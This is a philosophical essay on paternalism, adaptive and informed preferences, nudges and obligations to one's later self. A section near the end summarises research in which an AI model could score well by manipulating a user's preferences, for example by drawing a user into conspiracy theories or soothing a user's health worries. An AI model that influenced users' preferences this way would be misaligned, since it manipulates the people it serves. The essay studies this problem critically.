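Someone who thinks only getting what we want matters may not see what is wrong with the yawning friends, if Maya later gets more of what she wants as a nurse. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, distinguishes two things that such a person might value: the state of having a satisfied preference, and the content of the preferences people already have. If the state is what matters, we could improve the world by giving everyone an extra preference that two plus two should equal four. If the content is what matters, adding that preference achieves nothing, and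 Leo has to start from what Maya wants.

Tomasik mostly writes about the first view, but what he would want for himself fits the second better. He would ask another agent to do what he cares about most, not whatever would make him happiest. An agent who aimed only at his happiness would remove his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs. The philosopher Christoph Fehige expressed the general idea by saying that we have obligations "to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

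### Preferences based on mistakes or hardship

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, one should warn him and let him decide. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a gentler example. Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk will be hard on his stomach and that clear fluids would help. If he wants the milk to feel better, a friend who explains this and brings him broth is helping him with his own goal.

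In both cases the mistake is about how to get something the person wants. Tomasik mentions a harder case, a man who believes he wants lower taxes but would be better off in a society with higher ones. It is harder because we don't know why he wants lower taxes. If he wants to be richer, someone can correct his mistake by showing him the figures. But if he thinks he is entitled to keep what he earns, he may have made no factual mistake, and showing him the figures won't help him get what he wants.

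Hardship can also affect what people want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their physical situation, because they knew no other way of living. A helper who asked only what they were dissatisfied with might have concluded that they needed very little. Kanwal and Tran note that feminist scholars and scholars of race have long refused to take preferences formed under inequality at face value.

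The helper can begin by providing water and information, which leave the women free to form their own opinions, rather than by deciding what they ought to want. If they then ask for a clinic, she has learned that their earlier silence was a poor guide to what they wanted. If a woman still prefers some traditional arrangement after a real chance to leave it, that is better evidence that the preference is hers.

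Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that hardship has distorted someone's values. Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that deprived people often know what they are giving up. A woman who puts up with a bad marriage may want independence as much as anyone, but judge that she would lose her home and her children if she left. Her choice then reflects how few options she has. Lecturing her about self-respect would be insulting and useless, while offering her somewhere to live would serve a goal she already has.

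### Harmful preferences and the monument

No plausible version of the principle requires people to help with everything. Kant said we should make other people's ends our own only if those ends aren't immoral. John Harsanyi, who based morality on people's preferences, left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Someone who refuses to drive a burglar to a house he plans to rob isn't imposing a way of life on him. People who stop the burglar needn't claim to be doing it for his own good, since they are protecting his victims.

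This exception is easy to abuse, because almost anything a person does will upset somebody. Leo might say that Maya is harming him, since he can't bear to watch her waste her talents. If that counted as harm, he could veto anything he disapproved of. An opponent of birth control may likewise claim to be protecting others. That claim needs its own defence, and it differs from the claim the commenter rejected, that a ban would be a kindness to the women themselves.

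In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagined a more puzzling case, in which a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He harms no one else, and we can suppose that he knows exactly what hunger will do to him, so he is not making a mistake. Scanlon denied that the man's claim on others for help with the monument is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

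Suppose a charity has £50 left to give to one of two equally hungry men. The first would spend it on food, and the second on stone for his monument. The second man wants the stone more than the first wants the food. If only the strength of people's preferences counts, the charity should pay for the stone. Scanlon calls this kind of standard subjective. He thinks we usually judge how urgent people's claims are by an objective standard, which doesn't depend only on what they prefer.

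Thomas Nagel made a similar point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He thought that everyone has some reason to want a person's headache to end, but hardly any reason to care whether that person reaches the summit of Kilimanjaro, even if the person would put up with many headaches to get there.

One might reply that this is paternalism after all. If we are supposed to be helping the builder, and the monument matters more to him than food, it seems it should matter more to us too. Tomasik is more sympathetic to such preferences, and thinks that someone who cares about satisfying preferences should give some weight even to aliens' overriding goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Scanlon himself admitted that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

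The disagreement is smaller if we separate what the charity owes the builder from what it may do to him. Strangers may reasonably put food, health and shelter first when helping each other, partly because nearly everyone needs these things and partly because otherwise people could increase their share by wanting expensive things very intensely. This allows the charity to refuse to buy stone, as Kant's rule does, but it doesn't allow the charity to supervise the builder's meals or stop him from selling his food. The monument is a good example of a preference that others needn't do much to advance but mostly shouldn't interfere with.

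### What someone would want if they knew more

Many philosophers respond to cases like Lonnie's by saying that a helper should serve a person's informed preferences. Harsanyi thought the preferences that count are those someone would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Tomasik similarly appeals to what someone would want if he knew more, were wiser and had more experience.

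Nobody can ask this informed person anything, so the helper has to work out what he would want, and may conclude that he would want exactly what the helper wants. The opponent of birth control can use the same reasoning. She believes that contraception leads to damnation, and every woman she meets would presumably rather avoid damnation. In her opinion, the women are like the man on the bridge, and taking away their contraceptives gives them what they would want if they knew the truth. Anyone who thinks she is wrong about damnation will reject her conclusion, but from her point of view she is following the rule about informed preferences.

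Isaiah Berlin warned in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that once we believe we know what people's "real" selves want, we can ignore their actual wishes and bully them in the name of those selves.

Tomasik adds that there is more than one way to work out what a wiser version of someone would want, and that they may give very different answers. Maya might become wiser through a year working on a hospital ward or a year at sea, and might want different things in each case. He also asks how we would know that our second-guessing is more accurate than people's own understanding of themselves. Even when it is, people may resent being controlled, and leaders may abuse the power to control them. He agrees that we should usually err on the side of personal freedom.

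A helper can roughly estimate how accurate she needs to be before overruling someone. Suppose that overruling him leaves him 4 units better off if she is right about what he would want, and 6 units worse off if she is wrong, because he loses something he valued and resents the interference. She then has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6). If she could instead explain her view and let him decide, she would have to be right even more often to justify overruling him.

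People also guess at what their earlier selves would have wanted. Tomasik describes a boy who wants to be a palaeontologist and grows up to choose another career. Tomasik thinks the man plausibly isn't violating the boy's preference, because the boy really wanted to do whatever would make him happy and was wrong about what that would be. This is probably true of many boys. But the man has an interest in believing it, and if the boy cared more about dinosaurs than about being happy, he is no longer there to say so.

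### How people restrict one another's choices

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied how people decide what is good for others. They asked some participants, called choice architects, to decide which options other participants, called choosers, would have. Each option consisted of payments on particular dates. To give an example with made-up amounts, if a chooser could take €10 soon or €15 some months later, the architect could remove the €10 option.

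The architects frequently removed the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit. They also removed these options when all the payments were delayed, which suggests that they were not just protecting the choosers from present bias, the special pull of an immediate reward.

The researchers compared two explanations. An architect who often takes money too soon, and wishes she didn't, might want to save other people from the same temptation, or she might want them to live up to the standards she sets for herself. The architects acted as though they were trying to bring the choosers' decisions into line with their own aspirations, which fits the second explanation. Their behaviour in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

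This suggests that sincerely believing one is helping is weak evidence that one understands what the other person wants. It also makes the rule about informed preferences riskier, because a helper's mistakes will tend to favour her own ideals. The architects may still have been right about what was good for the choosers. They knew little about the choosers, and it can be reasonable to use oneself as a guide to a stranger.

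People seem to be less controlling when they can correct an obvious mistake with information. In *Free to Fail?* (2023), Björn Bartling and colleagues asked Americans whether they would step in when someone was about to choose something he didn't want because he had misunderstood his options. A large majority would give him the correct information, but only a minority would take away his freedom to choose. The researchers estimated that about a third of participants would intervene only in ways that left him free, while about half cared mainly about whether he ended up with what he wanted.

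That experiment specified what the person preferred, which real helpers often don't know. Ambuehl, Bernheim and two colleagues studied American food aid in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State* (2025). Many members of the public wanted to limit what recipients could choose, mostly because they had fixed views about the proper form of aid and less often because they thought limits would make recipients better off. They also misjudged what recipients wanted, so they restricted their choices more than they meant to.

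### Nudges that change the person who judges them

A nudge influences people's choices without removing options or significantly changing their prices. For example, an employer might enrol employees in a pension scheme but let them opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This condition seems to provide the protection that Kant's rule requires, since the employer has to ask whether employees will be glad of the pension by their own standards.

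The test works well if their standards stay the same. But suppose a government is short of police officers and sends graduates' applications to the police unless they ask for something else. Aneri would find police work frustrating as she is now, but she doesn't bother to change the form. After a few years in the police, she has come to value conformity and says she is better off than she would have been as a conservation officer. She judges the nudge a success, but only because it has changed her. If the government had nudged her towards conservation, she would probably have approved of that too.

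L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem themselves in 2019. Just asking Aneri beforehand can't solve it, because if such answers always decided the matter, nobody could ever justify nudging a person towards something she would come to appreciate. Mitrouchev and Buonomo write that Sunstein has come to think that when a person's selves disagree, one has to use some outside standard of what makes her life better, but they doubt that economists can agree on one. To give authority to people's most rational years, for instance, economists would have to decide which years those were, and some people make most sense of their lives at 24 and others at 67.

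Pettigrew proposed another test in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2023). The nudger has to take a weighted average of how the earlier and later selves would value the result, as Pettigrew recommends people do when making such choices for themselves. With the figures given earlier for Aneri and equal weights on her present and later selves, conservation scores 8 and police work 6.5, so the government shouldn't nudge her into the police. It could justify the nudge only if it gave her present self less than a fifth of the weight.

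This is an improvement, because the government can no longer win Aneri's approval just by changing her preferences. But a person who decides for herself can choose her own weights, within reason. If the government chooses them, a minister who needs police officers has an obvious motive to give Aneri's present self very little weight. It would be safer to use weights that Aneri would accept before the nudge, although a government that knew her well enough to do this could probably ask her which job she wanted instead.

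### Helpers who influence what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem more formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They wrote about AI assistants, but their definitions also apply to human helpers. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

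The assistant could serve her initial preferences throughout, serve whatever preferences she has at each moment, or judge everything by her final preferences. In symbols, let θₜ stand for Alice's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, and let R be the value she gives to what happens at each step. The three rules tell the assistant to maximise

- initial preferences: Σ R(θ₀, what happens at t)
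- current preferences: Σ R(θₜ, what happens at t)
- final preferences: Σ R(θ_H, what happens at t), where H is the end of the period.

The rule about final preferences gives the assistant the most freedom to manipulate Alice. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to live on fast food, she will approve of the whole period when she looks back. Under the rule, this counts as a success, even though she would have been horrified at the start.

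Serving the preferences a person has at each moment can lead to much the same result, although it sounds more respectful. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them. He values the first one he sees at −100 and each later one at +100. The first two cancel out, so an assistant that adds up these values scores higher by changing his preferences if it can show him three or more.

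Serving initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out believing them, the rule requires the assistant to keep him believing them and to draw him back in if he begins to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Under the rule, the assistant should encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, although he would rate every later step at −10.

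Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious lets the assistant act only if the result would be at least as good as the result of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Under this rule, the assistant could fix Alice's broken fridge, since she would want it fixed whatever she thought about fast food. But for Bob, the assistant could do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

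They use deliberately simple examples, which are enough to show that each rule can fail. They also point out that changing the story without changing the numbers can change people's intuitions. If Bob were a boy who dreads piano lessons but would come to love them, many people would approve of the influence they objected to before. No formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two stories, because they differ in how the preferences change and what they change to. The model also gives people no direct way to say which influences on their preferences they would welcome, as Maya does when she goes to the hypnotist.

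Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should pay attention to how people's preferences develop, not just to which ones a system satisfies. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation, and endorsed on reflection by the people themselves. These conditions resemble the signs of an acceptable change in one's own values, and they have the same weakness, since a person who has already changed will reflect with her new values. Somebody must also decide when the conditions have been met, and the Ambuehl experiment suggests that this person should be wary of her own ideals.

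### Giving to a later self

A woman of thirty can help herself at sixty in most of the ways that Leo can help Maya. She can save money, look after her health, keep her medical records, and write down what she has learned about the family business. She can even argue with her later self by leaving a letter that explains why she thought music was worth so much of her time. The older woman can't reply, but she is free to disregard the argument.

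Money is often a better present than the things one would buy with it. Suppose a woman loves sailing and could buy a boat now for her retirement. At sixty she will value it at 10 if she still loves sailing and at 2 if she doesn't. She thinks the two are equally likely, so the boat has an expected value of 6. If she saves the money instead, her older self can buy either a boat or a greenhouse, whichever she then prefers. Even if rising prices reduce the value of either to 9, the savings are worth 50% more than the boat. The disadvantage for the younger woman is that her older self may spend the money on something the younger woman would despise.

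That disadvantage is a useful test of her motives. If she would save only on condition that the older woman spent the money on sailing, she is mainly serving her present love of boats. She is entitled to goals of her own, but she shouldn't describe this as generosity to her later self. Scanlon's case suggests that the older woman has a strong claim to enough money for food, heating and medical care, and a much weaker one to enough for a monument that her younger self finds absurd.

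Shaping what the older woman will want is harder to avoid than shaping what a stranger wants. Leo can leave Maya alone, but thirty years of sailing, nursing or raising children will shape who a woman becomes. Kant's rule can't sensibly forbid this. A woman who loves sailing now doesn't need her older self's permission to take it up, even if doing so will probably make her love it later.

She needs a better justification if she tries to decide in advance what her older self will want, for example by cutting herself off from everyone who might interest her in anything else. She can't just say that her older self will be satisfied, because Leo could say the same about turning Maya into a nurse. She also can't rely on her right to run her own life, because her older self will have that right too. She might have a good enough reason if she were preventing an addiction, or a cruelty that she had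 seen develop in her father. But if she only fears that she will stop caring about boats, she can write the letter, put the money in the bank and let her older self decide.
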